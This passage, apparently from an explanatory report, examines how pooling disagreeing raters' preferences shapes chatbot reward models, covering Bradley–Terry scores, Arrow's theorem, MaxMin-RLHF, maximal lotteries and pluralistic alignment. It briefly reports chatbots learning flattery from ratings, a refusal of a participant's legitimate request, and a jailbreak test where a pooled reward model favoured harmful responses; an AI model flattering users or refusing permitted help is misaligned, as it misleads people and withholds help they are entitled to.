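Men were nearly three times as likely as women to be excluded. The 15-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it could be due to chance, but that isn't very likely. Perhaps more of the men rushed, or more of them had unusual views about safety. The counts don't show which explanation is right, but the exclusions reduced the share of men in a pool that had been almost evenly split by sex.

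The exclusions also affect how to interpret the results for agreement within groups. Latine raters agreed with one another unusually well, and the filter can't have produced that agreement because it removed none of them. It could have raised agreement among White men, the most cohesive group in GRASP, since some of the five excluded White raters may have been men who disagreed with the rest. The released data include the excluded raters, so other researchers can check this.

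Keeping every rater is also a problem, because enough careless ones can change close verdicts. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing sincere disagreement from error needs more work. Repeating some questions can help. HUMAINE instead filtered participants by effort. According to Petrova and colleagues, it used a language model to detect one-word messages, repeated pasted text and other signs of lost interest, and removed participants after three warnings. This affected less than 1.6% of participants. Filtering by effort doesn't penalise anyone for preferring the less popular chatbot, though it could misjudge people who naturally write very short messages.

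### Three meanings of "artefact"

Someone who calls a ranking an artefact of recruitment may mean that the result was due to chance. With 100 raters, the 52% for A in the earlier example could easily have been 47%, even with the same recruitment sites and quotas. Recruiting more raters reduces this variation, and repeated sampling shows how large it is.

The pool of raters may lack people it was supposed to include. If the ranking is meant to describe all adults but the raters are mostly young graduates, adding another 10,000 young graduates will make the result more precise without correcting its bias. The remedy is to recruit the missing people and, once enough of them have joined, use weighting to correct the proportions.

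Third, the ranking may depend on whom it is meant to represent. Even if we knew the preferences of groups X and Y exactly, with no sampling error and nobody missing, A's share of the vote would still vary with the target population.

| Target population | Share of group X | Preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| National population | 20% | 44% |
| Each group counted equally | 50% | 50% |
| The chatbot's users, if 70% belong to X | 70% | 54% |

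B wins in the national population, A wins among users, and the two tie if each group counts equally. Each result is correct for its target, so the developer can't choose between them by collecting a larger or better sample. A company that wants to please its customers has reason to choose the users, while a government service might choose the whole population, including people who have never used a chatbot but are affected by its decisions.

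*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists several groups whose preferences InstructGPT could follow: the company that trains the model, the customers who build products with it, the people who use those products, and the wider public. Its training prompts came largely from OpenAI's customers. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that began with its employees, which tilted the group towards people in its own networks. The paper also suggests that when a text particularly affects a minority, developers may want to give more weight to raters from that minority. In the example, if X were that minority and received more than half the weight on such prompts, A would win on those prompts and B on all others.

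## What happens when disagreeing raters are pooled into one ranking?

When raters disagree, a pooled ranking can put one response first even though most raters prefer another. Which response ranks first depends on the rule for combining judgments, which other responses raters saw, and how many raters of each kind took part. Social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, explains much of this, and researchers have applied it to chatbot training since about 2023.

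### One prompt, three responses

In the example of the father's blood pressure tablets, response A warns of the dangers and response B helps with the conversation. Suppose there is also a response C, a clumsier version of B, and that 60% of raters care most about the medical warning, so they rank the responses A, B, C. The other 40% want help with the conversation and rank them B, C, A. All of them would answer the same way next week.

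| | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | – | 60% | 60% | 1.2 |
| Response B | 40% | – | 100% | 1.4 |
| Response C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.4 |

Suppose 60% of raters rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each rival by a majority, but B wins the most comparisons overall because everyone prefers it to C. If raters judge the three pairs equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. These scores imply that B beats A 58% of the time, but A actually wins 60% of those comparisons. A chatbot trained on the scores would shift towards responses like B.

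If we remove C, A comes first, even though no rater has changed their mind about A and B. Adding weak copies of B raises the share of raters A needs to come first, from more than two-thirds with one copy to more than three-quarters with two. Such copies are likely in practice, because developers often draw all the responses from one model.

The winner also depends on how many raters are recruited from each group. If the second group made up 55% of the pool, B would win under both rules, beating A by 55% to 45% and earning the highest total (1.55, against 0.9 for A and 0.55 for C). The rules disagree only while the first group makes up between half and two-thirds of the pool, so reweighting the raters can change the winner under one rule and not the other.

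How often raters compare each pair can also determine the ranking. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either of the other pairs, A would have the highest Bradley–Terry score.

### Why the scores follow total wins

Ranking by total wins is called the *Borda count*. In an election, each voter gives a candidate one point for every rival they rank lower. B gets one point from each rater in the first group and two from each in the second, or 1.4 on average.

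Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that Bradley–Terry scores put responses in the same order as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted wins add up to its actual wins. For B, the predicted win rates are 58% against A and 82% against C, and the actual rates are 40% and 100%. Both pairs add up to 140%. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so the scores put responses in the same order as their actual totals, which is the Borda order.

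One could defend B's victory. The second group puts B two places above A, while the first group puts A only one place above B, so perhaps the second group has the stronger preference. If a first place is worth 1 to every rater, a second place 0.5 and a third place 0, B is worth 0.7 on average and A only 0.6.

But a ranking may be a poor guide to how much someone cares. If the first group values A at 1, B at 0.1 and C at 0, B's average drops to 0.46 and A's stays at 0.6. The comparisons would be the same in both cases. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the order of average values from such comparisons, however many there are.

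### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't available to the reward model. It includes who the rater is, as well as the day of the week or the instructions the rater followed. If the 60–40 split came from raters' changing moods rather than from two groups with different preferences, pooling would override only passing preferences, which seems much less serious than overriding the same people every time.

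Their main example is a chatbot that advises school students on college applications. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly and hurts poorer students badly. Suppose, using invented numbers, that mentioning the grant makes a response 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. Mentioning it would then benefit users by 1.2 points on average, but four out of five would prefer responses that leave it out.

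Pooling recovers the order of average values if people's departures from the average are random and equally spread for every response. It can fail when some responses divide people and others don't. Siththaranjan and colleagues simulated options numbered from 0 to 1. Options below 0.8 were worth their own number, while the rest were worth either twice their number or nothing, with equal chance. Option 0.9 is therefore worth 0.9 on average, more than option 0.79, but it wins only about 50% of its comparisons, against 89% for option 0.79. The fitted scores closely followed these win rates.

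They also ran a test with real comparisons from Anthropic, where raters had judged some pairs of responses for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The test used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response.

| Reward model trained on | Preferred the harmful response to a jailbreak | Matched raters on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 52.4% | 72.6% |
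| Harmlessness comparisons | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model chose the harmful response far more often than the one trained on harmlessness alone. As a partial remedy, the researchers trained a model to estimate a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Ranking responses by the low end of the range cut the rate of harmful choices from 25.1% to 13.4% in the better of two versions, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only two points. A wide range is a sign of hidden context, but developers can't tell from it whether the cause is a difference between groups, between individuals or between one person's moods.

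The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If just over a third of the first group pretended to prefer C to B, A would come first. Paid raters have little to gain from this, but supporters of one company might try it on a public leaderboard.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

In the example so far, the majority has a consistent ranking of A, B, C, but with three groups it may not. Suppose a third of raters rank the responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. This is a *majority cycle*. The man choosing among three flats had the same problem, with rent, size and commute in place of the three groups. Here, though, each rater's ranking is consistent, and only the majority's preferences form a cycle. Whichever response a developer puts first, two-thirds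 of raters prefer one of the others.

Bradley–Terry scores do not show the cycle. All three responses get the same score, so the formula predicts an even split in every pair, but every pair splits two to one. If the first group grows to 40% and the others shrink to 30% each, the cycle remains, but the scores now rank the responses A, B, C. A developer could not tell from that ranking that 60% of raters prefer C to A.

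The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that this kind of difficulty has no general solution. His theorem is about rules that turn the rankings of two or more people into one ranking of at least three options. No such rule can meet all four of these conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain.* The rule accepts every possible combination of complete, transitive rankings, and the result is always complete and transitive.
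- *Pareto.* If everyone prefers A to B, the result puts A above B.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* The order of A and B in the result depends only on how each person orders A and B.
- *No dictator.* There is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.

Majority voting meets the last three conditions but can produce a cycle. The Borda count, and so the Bradley–Terry formula under the assumptions above, meets all of them except independence. Suppose the 40% group in the first example moves C below A, so that it now ranks the responses B, A, C. A's total rises from 1.2 to 1.6 while B's stays at 1.4, so A overtakes B even though nobody has changed their view of which of the two is better.

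Arrow's theorem rules out a pooling method that works for every possible combination of rankings. Real raters may never produce the combinations that cause problems, so the theorem doesn't imply that every pooled ranking is arbitrary. For example, if responses differed only in length, and each rater liked a response less the further it was from that rater's ideal length, majority preferences could not form a cycle.

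The theorem also assumes that the rule uses only rankings. If a score of 70 meant the same from every rater, a developer could average the scores and satisfy the remaining conditions. That is doubtful in PRISM, where people seem to use the scale differently. The theorem matters only when one ranking has to serve everyone, so it doesn't rule out a chatbot that gives different users different responses.

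### One reward model for two groups

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, examine how much a group loses when developers train a chatbot on everyone's judgments instead of that group's own. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features and that training penalises the chatbot for moving far from its starting point. Their theorem then has this form:

loss to the group ≥ constant × distinctness × (1 − group's share of raters)

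Distinctness measures how much the group's choices differ from other people's, and a distinctive group always loses something. The constant depends on the features and the training settings.

The paper calls this an impossibility result, which makes it sound more dramatic than it is. If two groups want different responses to the same prompt, any chatbot that treats them alike will fall short for at least one. The formula also barely distinguishes tiny minorities from fairly large ones, since its last factor is 0.99 for a group of 1% and 0.8 for a group of 20%.

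The experiments are more informative about how quickly a minority loses out. Chakraborty and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of raters with different tastes, trained a single reward model on the groups' pooled choices, and measured how often it correctly predicted each group's choices. The last column below averages the two groups' results, weighted by each group's share of the training data.

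| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Accuracy for the whole mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% | 69% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% | 65% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% | 69% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% | 69% |

Most of the damage occurs by the time one group outnumbers the other two to one. At ten to one, the reward model is wrong about the minority more often than it is right. A developer who tested it on a similar mix of raters would see the same 69% score as with equal groups, so the test would not reveal the problem.

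Their alternative, MaxMin-RLHF, first sorts raters into clusters by repeatedly assigning each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices and then refitting the models. It then trains the chatbot, at each step improving it for the cluster that currently has the lowest expected reward.

In a small test with film reviews, 80% of simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Ordinary training on the pooled ratings produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin produced reviews that were both positive and short. The minority's preference could therefore have been met without sacrificing the majority's.

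In a larger test on the two tastes from the table, the MaxMin chatbot beat the original model 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A chatbot trained on the ten-to-one mix won 55.1% of the time by the majority's standards and 45.1% by the minority's. The minority's gain is promising but uncertain, because each figure is based on 50 test prompts and has a standard error of about 7 points, and GPT-4 served as both rater and judge.

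MaxMin ignores group size, so a cluster of 1% of raters could determine the result for everyone else. It also has to compare scores between groups. Adding a constant to all of one group's Bradley–Terry scores doesn't change the predictions for that group, but it can change which group looks worst off. The developer therefore has to choose a common zero point, because the raters' comparisons alone don't supply one.

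### A response can lose even if everyone prefers it

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) tests reward models against two conditions, Arrow's Pareto condition and *pairwise majority consistency*. The second requires the pooled ranking to match the majority's preferences whenever those form a consistent ranking. The Bradley–Terry scores in the first example violate it, because they rank the responses B, A, C while the majority ranks them A, B, C.

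Bradley–Terry scores meet the Pareto condition when each response can have any score and raters judge every pair equally often. But a reward model also has to score responses that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features of the text. Ge and colleagues prove that if the score is a weighted sum of fixed features, a response can rank below one that every rater likes less.

Their proof uses three responses and a near-copy of each. We can follow it by calling the two features detail and warmth.

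| Response | Detail, compared with R | Warmth, compared with R |
|---|---|---|
| P | 2 more | 1 more |
| Q | 1 more | 1 more |
| Near-copy of R | very slightly less | very slightly more |

Suppose 60% of raters like both warmth and detail but care far more about warmth, and rank the main responses P, Q, R from best to worst. The other 40% dislike detail, don't care about warmth, and rank them R, Q, P. Both groups prefer a near-copy of R to R itself, the first because the copy is warmer and the second because it is less detailed.

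The reward model, however, has only two weights to fit all the comparisons. The best compromise across P, Q and R gives detail a weight of about 0.27 and warmth a weight of about zero. The near-copy has slightly less detail, so it scores below R, even though everyone prefers it to R.

The same failure occurs with a wide range of other fitting methods. Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical, and the unanimous preference in the proof concerns two almost identical responses. Real reward models also learn their features during training rather than using two fixed ones. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) examine whether richer reward models or different comparison data could restore the Pareto condition, and suggest designing the dataset with that goal. They treat written principles as the voters, so in their version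 of the failure, a response that is less helpful and more toxic than another gets the higher reward.

Ge and colleagues propose a different rule, adapted from Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many others they beat by a majority. A beats two, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. The adapted rule meets both conditions even when scores are weighted sums. It helps less when majorities form a cycle. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) notes that majority consistency sets no requirement in that case, because no ranking can match every majority.

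### How far pooled training can fall short of the best average

A developer might accept that some people lose out, as long as the average person does well. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether training on comparisons achieves a good average. They assume that each person values each response between 0 and 1, and chooses between two responses according to a Bradley–Terry formula in which the gap between that person's values is multiplied by a number β. The higher β is, the more reliably people choose the response they value more. When β is 5, someone who values A at 1 and B at 0 chooses A 99% of the time, while someone whose values differ by 0.1 chooses the response they value more 62% of the time. A method's *distortion* is the best achievable average value divided by the average value the method delivers, in the population where that ratio is largest.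 A distortion of 2 means that people could end up with half the average value they might have had.

Suppose 19% of people value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and B at 0.1. With β at 5, B wins 50.5% of the comparisons because the people who slightly prefer B far outnumber those who strongly prefer A. A reward model would therefore score B higher, even though A's average value is 0.19, 2.3 times B's 0.081.

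Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

This is about 1.3 when β is 2 and 2.5 when β is 5, so more reliable raters make the worst case worse. This happens because a person's inconsistency, a nuisance in most of the studies of raters, helps show how strong their preference is. When people waver between two responses, their split choices show that the difference matters little to them. If they always choose the one they like slightly more, their answers look the same as those of people who care intensely.

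They then compare ordinary reward-model training, which fits a score for each response, with *Nash learning from human feedback*, which searches for a mix of responses that wins at least half of its comparisons with any alternative.

| Method | Distortion with no limit on how far the chatbot can change | Distortion when it must stay close to the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model training | at least about β, at most of order β² | grows at least exponentially with β |
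| Nash learning | about β/2 | about β/2 |

Developers normally keep the chatbot close to the original model, so the last column is the relevant one. Direct preference optimisation has the same distortion as reward-model training. If the two responses in a pair aren't drawn independently, the distortion of reward-model training has no upper limit for a given β. The negatively correlated sampling that Zhang and colleagues recommend doesn't draw responses independently, so it doesn't rule out this worst case.

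All of these figures are for the least favourable population mathematically possible, so the loss among actual users could be far smaller. They also depend on treating one person's 0.5 as equal to another's, and the average as the right thing to maximise.

### Choosing by lottery

Nash learning is the training version of an older voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. Instead of a ranking, the rule produces a probability for each option, chosen so that no rival would win more than half of its comparisons against a random draw. Take the cycle with groups of 40%, 30% and 30%. The maximal lottery picks A with probability 0.4, B with 0.2 and C with 0.4. Against A, this draw wins

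0.4 × 50% + 0.2 × 30% + 0.4 × 60% = 50%

and the same holds against B and C. The first term counts a meeting of A with itself as half a win. C gets as much weight as A, although the Bradley–Terry scores put it last.

A lottery doesn't necessarily protect minorities. If one option beats every other option in a majority vote, the maximal lottery always picks it. In the first example, it would always pick A, so 40% of users would get the response they like least.

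In *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) criticise maximal lotteries for this reason, and because a small change in the mix of raters can shift the probabilities sharply. Their *robust lottery* gives the worst-served group the best possible guarantee across a range of possible mixes. If the range includes every mix, the robust lottery in the first example would choose A and B half the time each, whether the groups split 60–40 or 90–10.

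They tested the idea on whole chatbots instead of single responses. One dataset had 37,109 Arena votes on 23 chatbots, grouped by whether the prompt was in English, Polish, Russian or Chinese. The ordinary lottery always picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the robust one divided its choices among Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. They also used HUMAINE votes on 15 chatbots and grouped the raters by ethnicity or politics. In votes set aside for testing, robust lotteries generally did better for the worst-served groups and slightly worse for the best-served.

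How much groups gain from this depends on how often they really have opposite preferences. For HUMAINE, Khalaf and colleagues chart the reversals pair by pair and describe the variation as substantial, but give no overall rate. Many of the reversals could be due to chance. The 15 chatbots form 105 pairs, and the smallest ethnic group cast 1,392 votes, or about 13 per pair, which gives each win rate a standard error of 14 percentage points. The political groups cast about 30 votes per pair, for an error of 9 points. The tests also left out age, the trait that changed HUMAINE's ranking most.

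For Arena, the five most divisive chatbot pairs had reported reversal rates of 42% to 47%. The reversal rate is the chance that two language groups, drawn at random in proportion to their votes, favour different chatbots. It can't exceed 50% when every group favours one of the two. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4 had the highest rate. Opus won among the 54 English votes, while Gemini won among the 5 Chinese, 17 Polish and 10 Russian votes. English votes made up 62.8% of the total, so the rate is 2 × 0.628 × 0.372, or 46.7%.

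The calculation does not account for how large each majority was, and a majority among five votes means very little. If every vote were a coin toss, the three smaller groups would all oppose the English one in about an eighth of the 253 pairs, or around 30. Finding five such pairs is therefore weak evidence of a real difference between languages.

### Are majority cycles common?

Pooling disagreeing raters probably doesn't produce cycles among the best chatbots, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, though few datasets can show whether it does so among individual responses. Khalaf and colleagues illustrate a cycle with invented figures for Spanish speakers, but in their real Arena data the maximal lottery settled on Gemini 2.5 Pro. A maximal lottery settles on one chatbot only if no rival beats it by a majority, so Gemini 2.5 Pro can't have been part of a cycle in the pooled votes. Lower-ranked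 chatbots could still form cycles. But if three chatbots are equally popular and each pair is decided by luck, the results will form a cycle a quarter of the time, so a cycle among closely matched chatbots isn't good evidence of conflicting tastes.

Cycles also arise only from fairly specific kinds of disagreement. Two groups can't create one if everyone within each group agrees, because the larger group's ranking is then the majority's ranking. If many raters each picked one of the six possible rankings of three responses at random, there would be a cycle about 9% of the time. Cycles are more likely when there are more responses to rank, but shared tastes, such as the general liking for longer responses in PRISM, should make them rarer.

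To look for cycles among responses to a single prompt, researchers need many people to judge every pair, and the large datasets weren't built for this. PRISM participants rarely saw the same responses. Community Alignment raters chose the best of four, so the order of the other three is unknown. The smaller DICES set has over a hundred verdicts on each response, but safe-or-unsafe verdicts cannot produce a cycle, because the majority in any pair favours the response that more people called safe.

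The conflict between A and B in the first example can arise without a cycle. It requires only two groups of raters, one modestly larger than the other, and a third response that is a weaker version of A or B.

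## Who defends a single shared ranking, and what do others propose instead?

Defenders of a single shared ranking argue that people agree often enough for a pooled ranking to serve most of them. Hardly anyone claims that it captures what everybody wants. Some critics want chatbots to respond differently to different people, others want developers to write down how a chatbot should behave, and a few philosophers and computer scientists think preferences are the wrong thing to aim for.

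### The case for pooling

Pooled training has worked well for the people whose ratings went into it. In PRISM-X, tuning a chatbot on everyone's ratings brought most of the improvement, and adapting it to each person added little. Even a personalised chatbot needs a pooled starting point. The one in PRISM-X had a generic code for people it had no ratings from. Kirk and colleagues describe this code as capturing the preferences common to all its raters.

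Prolific goes further and concludes that people mostly agree on which response is better, although HUMAINE participants never judged the same responses. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) provides better support, because about 1,000 participants ranked a fixed set of four responses to each prompt. A language model ranked the same four by applying the Model Spec, the company's public document on how its chatbots should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time, even though OpenAI had picked prompts on which opinions could reasonably differ. If that figure counts pairs of responses, two participants chosen at random would agree on at least 68% of pairs (0.8² + 0.2²), and on more if some pairs were more one-sided than others.

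One objection is that a shared ranking could go against the same people's preferences every time. OpenAI's average doesn't show whether this happens, but the company reports that the gaps clustered in a few areas, such as political content, sexual content and criticism of conspiracy theories. A defender of pooling can reply that developers could treat those subjects separately and use a shared ranking for requests like recipes and cover letters, which are closer to what most HUMAINE participants asked about.

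Training on ratings also rewards flattery. Kirk and colleagues found that tuning on PRISM ratings made chatbots more likely to tell people what they wanted to hear and to seek a relationship with them. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026) also warn in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* that reward models trained on large, mixed datasets can absorb a bias towards flattery. Flattery is a serious problem with training on ratings, but it isn't a reason to prefer personal rankings to a pooled one, because the individually tuned chatbot in Kirk's study changed in the same way.

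### What people ask for in their own words

A stronger argument against a single standard is that some wishes contradict each other. Before PRISM participants talked to any chatbot, they wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted all 1,500 answers by the values they mentioned. Two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately, so the study's percentages are approximate.

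Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. People who didn't mention it may still care about truth, because they wrote whatever came to mind first and may not have thought to ask for something so basic.

Participants also meant different things by truth. Some wanted sources and expert consensus, some wanted to hear all sides and decide for themselves, and some wanted facts that others might find offensive. One response can often satisfy all three groups, although Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale suggest that their ideas of truth may be incompatible. For example, a response about a new drug can cite the trials, mention a dissenting view and state what is still unknown. The ideas do conflict when someone thinks the experts are the source of the bias. One participant asked about the safety of COVID vaccines and thought the factually correct responses were propaganda.

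On two other matters, people asked for opposite things.

| Feature | Participants who mentioned it | Wanted it | Mixed | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-like behaviour | 229 | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails (limits on what a chatbot will say or do) | 162 | 65% | 11% | 23% |

One person wanted to feel they were talking to a real person, while another wrote that the AI "should not sound human". A user setting could satisfy both. Some participants in effect described this kind of setting when they asked for a default with exceptions, such as never sounding human unless the user requests it. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that comparisons between two responses can't capture such rules. A single comparison can't, but a reward model could learn the rule from enough prompts with and without the request.

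Guardrails are harder to settle this way because people also care about what chatbots tell others. Someone who wrote "Don't help terrorists" won't be satisfied if only their own chatbot refuses. Another participant said that a book with detailed information about suicide methods had reduced their suicidal thoughts, and that a chatbot had refused to help them rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent. Looser settings might help this person a lot but wouldn't satisfy someone who wants the same information withheld from everyone.

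Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also take the persistence of factual errors in chatbots as a sign that current training fails to identify what people want. But errors may persist because they are hard to prevent or because raters miss them. The researchers checked 50 PRISM conversations and found 12 responses with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the user had picked the response with the most mistakes. People who want accurate answers can still reward false ones, whether or not developers pool their ratings.

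### One question answered three ways

*Pluralism* is the usual name for the view that a chatbot should serve people with different values instead of an average person. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that variation between people is information about what they want, but pooled training treats it as noise. They define three forms of pluralism. To compare them, suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her family should tell her grandmother that she has only a few months to live.

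- *Overton pluralism.* The response covers every reasonable answer. It might explain that telling her would let her say goodbye and settle her affairs, that some people prefer to wait until the patient asks, and that some families feel it is kinder to carry the knowledge for her. The name comes from the Overton window, a term in political science for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable.
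- *Steerable pluralism.* The response follows a particular perspective. If the woman says that in her family the young shield the old from bad news, the chatbot helps her do that well. If she says that her grandmother has always hated secrets, it helps her find the words.
- *Distributional pluralism.* The chatbot gives each answer as often as some chosen population would. If 70% of that population would tell the grandmother, the chatbot recommends telling her in 70% of conversations and advises against it in the other 30%.

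Developers could adopt Overton pluralism and keep a shared ranking, as long as it puts responses that cover several perspectives near the top. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports the view that this approach fits existing training methods, because longer responses often include several perspectives already. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes training a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined a general model with several community-specific ones.

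It is hard to decide which answers are reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it. A widely held mistake could meet the second condition, and a response that gave it equal room would mislead people. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each answer has, but note that language models do this poorly. A balanced response may also be of little use to someone who has already heard the arguments and wants help deciding.

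Steerable pluralism requires different rankings for different people or perspectives. It also risks stereotyping if the chatbot has to guess the perspective from a few traits. Durmus and colleagues saw this when they asked a model to answer as a Russian. The woman's nationality would be a poor guide to what her grandmother wants to know.

Distributional pluralism seems a bad way to give advice, since the family could ask twice and get opposite recommendations. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it mainly for simulating a population, for example to test a survey before running it. A distributionally pluralistic model would reproduce harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity, and someone would still have to choose the population. For a general chatbot, that is the same choice developers make when they weight a pool of raters.

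### Agreeing with the user too much

The case for personalisation is simple when only the user is affected. A person who likes short responses has no reason to read long ones just because most other people like them. In their free-text answers, 12% of PRISM participants asked for adaptation to the situation or to themselves, and only about 1% rejected it. Returning participants whom Kirk and colleagues asked about personalisation preferred methods that rely on their ratings or stated wishes over methods that infer their tastes from demographic traits or chat history.

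But a chatbot that learns someone's preferences may also learn to tell them what they want to hear. Suppose the participant who mistook correct information about vaccines for propaganda kept rating such responses badly. A chatbot tuned only on those ratings would gradually come to confirm the suspicion. In a pooled ranking, other people's ratings would mostly outweigh them. Pooling can therefore protect someone from their own mistakes, though not when most raters share them.

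A chatbot that matches a prejudiced user's preferences can also harm other people. One prompt in OpenAI's study came from an invented manager who thought women were too emotional to lead and wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. A chatbot that matched the manager's preferences would explain how. Participants, on average, rated that kind of help negatively, even when it stayed within the law.

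Supporters of personalisation usually accept limits. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe a proposal for "personalisation within bounds", in which people can adjust a chatbot to their liking as long as it doesn't break certain community rules. OpenAI's *Our approach to localization* describes a similar policy for adapting its products to different countries, in which some rules apply everywhere and define what local versions may change.

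This answers the objection about the manager, but it also partly supports the case for a common standard, because somebody has to set the limits and people who disagree about guardrails can't each have their own. Such limits also don't fully cover the vaccine sceptic's case, because a false belief can harm the person who holds it without breaking a rule meant to protect others.

### Write the standard down

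Developers could have raters apply written rules instead of asking them what they like. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) calls this *prescriptive* annotation. In *descriptive* annotation, raters give their own opinions, and disagreement is part of the result. The paper considers both useful for different purposes. A researcher who wants to know what people find hateful needs descriptive labels, while a company that wants to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones. The paper criticises datasets whose creators never chose between the two, because the labels neither record a clear range of opinions nor reflect one rule applied consistently.

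To show how much the instructions matter, Röttger and colleagues randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20 and had them label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement between raters | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether you personally feel the post is hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

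Fleiss' kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The figures imply that about four-fifths of the labels in the first group were the same. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would agree about two-thirds of the time, so 74% agreement is poor. The short definition didn't help, and raters given it disagreed about much the same posts as the people who gave personal opinions. Only the detailed guidelines made a large difference.

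The 20 people could have reached 94% agreement because somebody else had already decided most of the difficult cases, without coming to share a view of hate speech. In the example of the father's blood pressure tablets, attentive raters would almost all choose response A if the guideline required the medical warning to come first, and response B if it required the answer to come first. Agreement would be high in both cases, so it wouldn't show which guideline was better.

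Written rules have an advantage over a reward model because people can read them and argue that a particular rule is wrong, whereas a reward model gives only a score. Sodhi and colleagues at OpenAI had to train a separate system to translate reward models into readable criteria. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* likewise defends the Spec as a document the public can consult and criticise. Written rules also make disagreement between raters more useful, because it shows that someone misapplied a rule or that the rules are unclear.

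This only makes a company accountable if it publishes the rules. Röttger and colleagues mention Facebook's 300-page guidelines for moderators, which the public learned about from a whistleblower in 2021. Publishing the rules also doesn't settle who should write them. If marginalised people don't help write them, the rules can exclude their views more thoroughly than a vote would, because raters who disagree with a rule must apply it anyway.

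No guidelines cover every case, so raters must still use their own judgment, and some of their biases remain. OpenAI admits that its own guidelines, the Model Spec, are underspecified and that different language models may rank responses differently when they apply them. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) proposes recording which guideline a rater used for each item, to make these judgments easier to check. Projects usually keep the label but not the guideline behind it, so nobody can later tell whether an odd label came from a bad rule or from a rater who misread a good one.

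### Judge a chatbot by its role

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the premise, shared by pooling and personalisation, that a chatbot should satisfy preferences. They argue that people form preferences from reasons and values, which a preference alone leaves out. A person's preferences can also change over time or conflict between situations, so it isn't clear what matching them would mean. Adding up many people's preferences makes matters worse, because the total may not reflect what is good for people or what they could accept.

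They propose that AI systems follow the norms of their social role. When a student asks for the solution to an equation, a good tutor gives a hint first, even if the student would rather have the answer, while a good calculator just gives the answer. The student and the question are the same, so the student's preferences can't explain the difference. For a general-purpose chatbot, the standard would be what a good assistant does.

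*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) argues that raters' choices are better understood as judgments of whether a response is good *of its kind*, and may not be preferences at all. A rater who works on a tutoring chatbot may choose a response that gives a hint over one that gives the answer, even though she would want the answer if she were the student. Her choice is useful to a developer only if the developer knows which standard she was applying. The paper adds that the ratings are fixed when developers collect them, so a chatbot trained on them will keep following old norms after people's views have changed.

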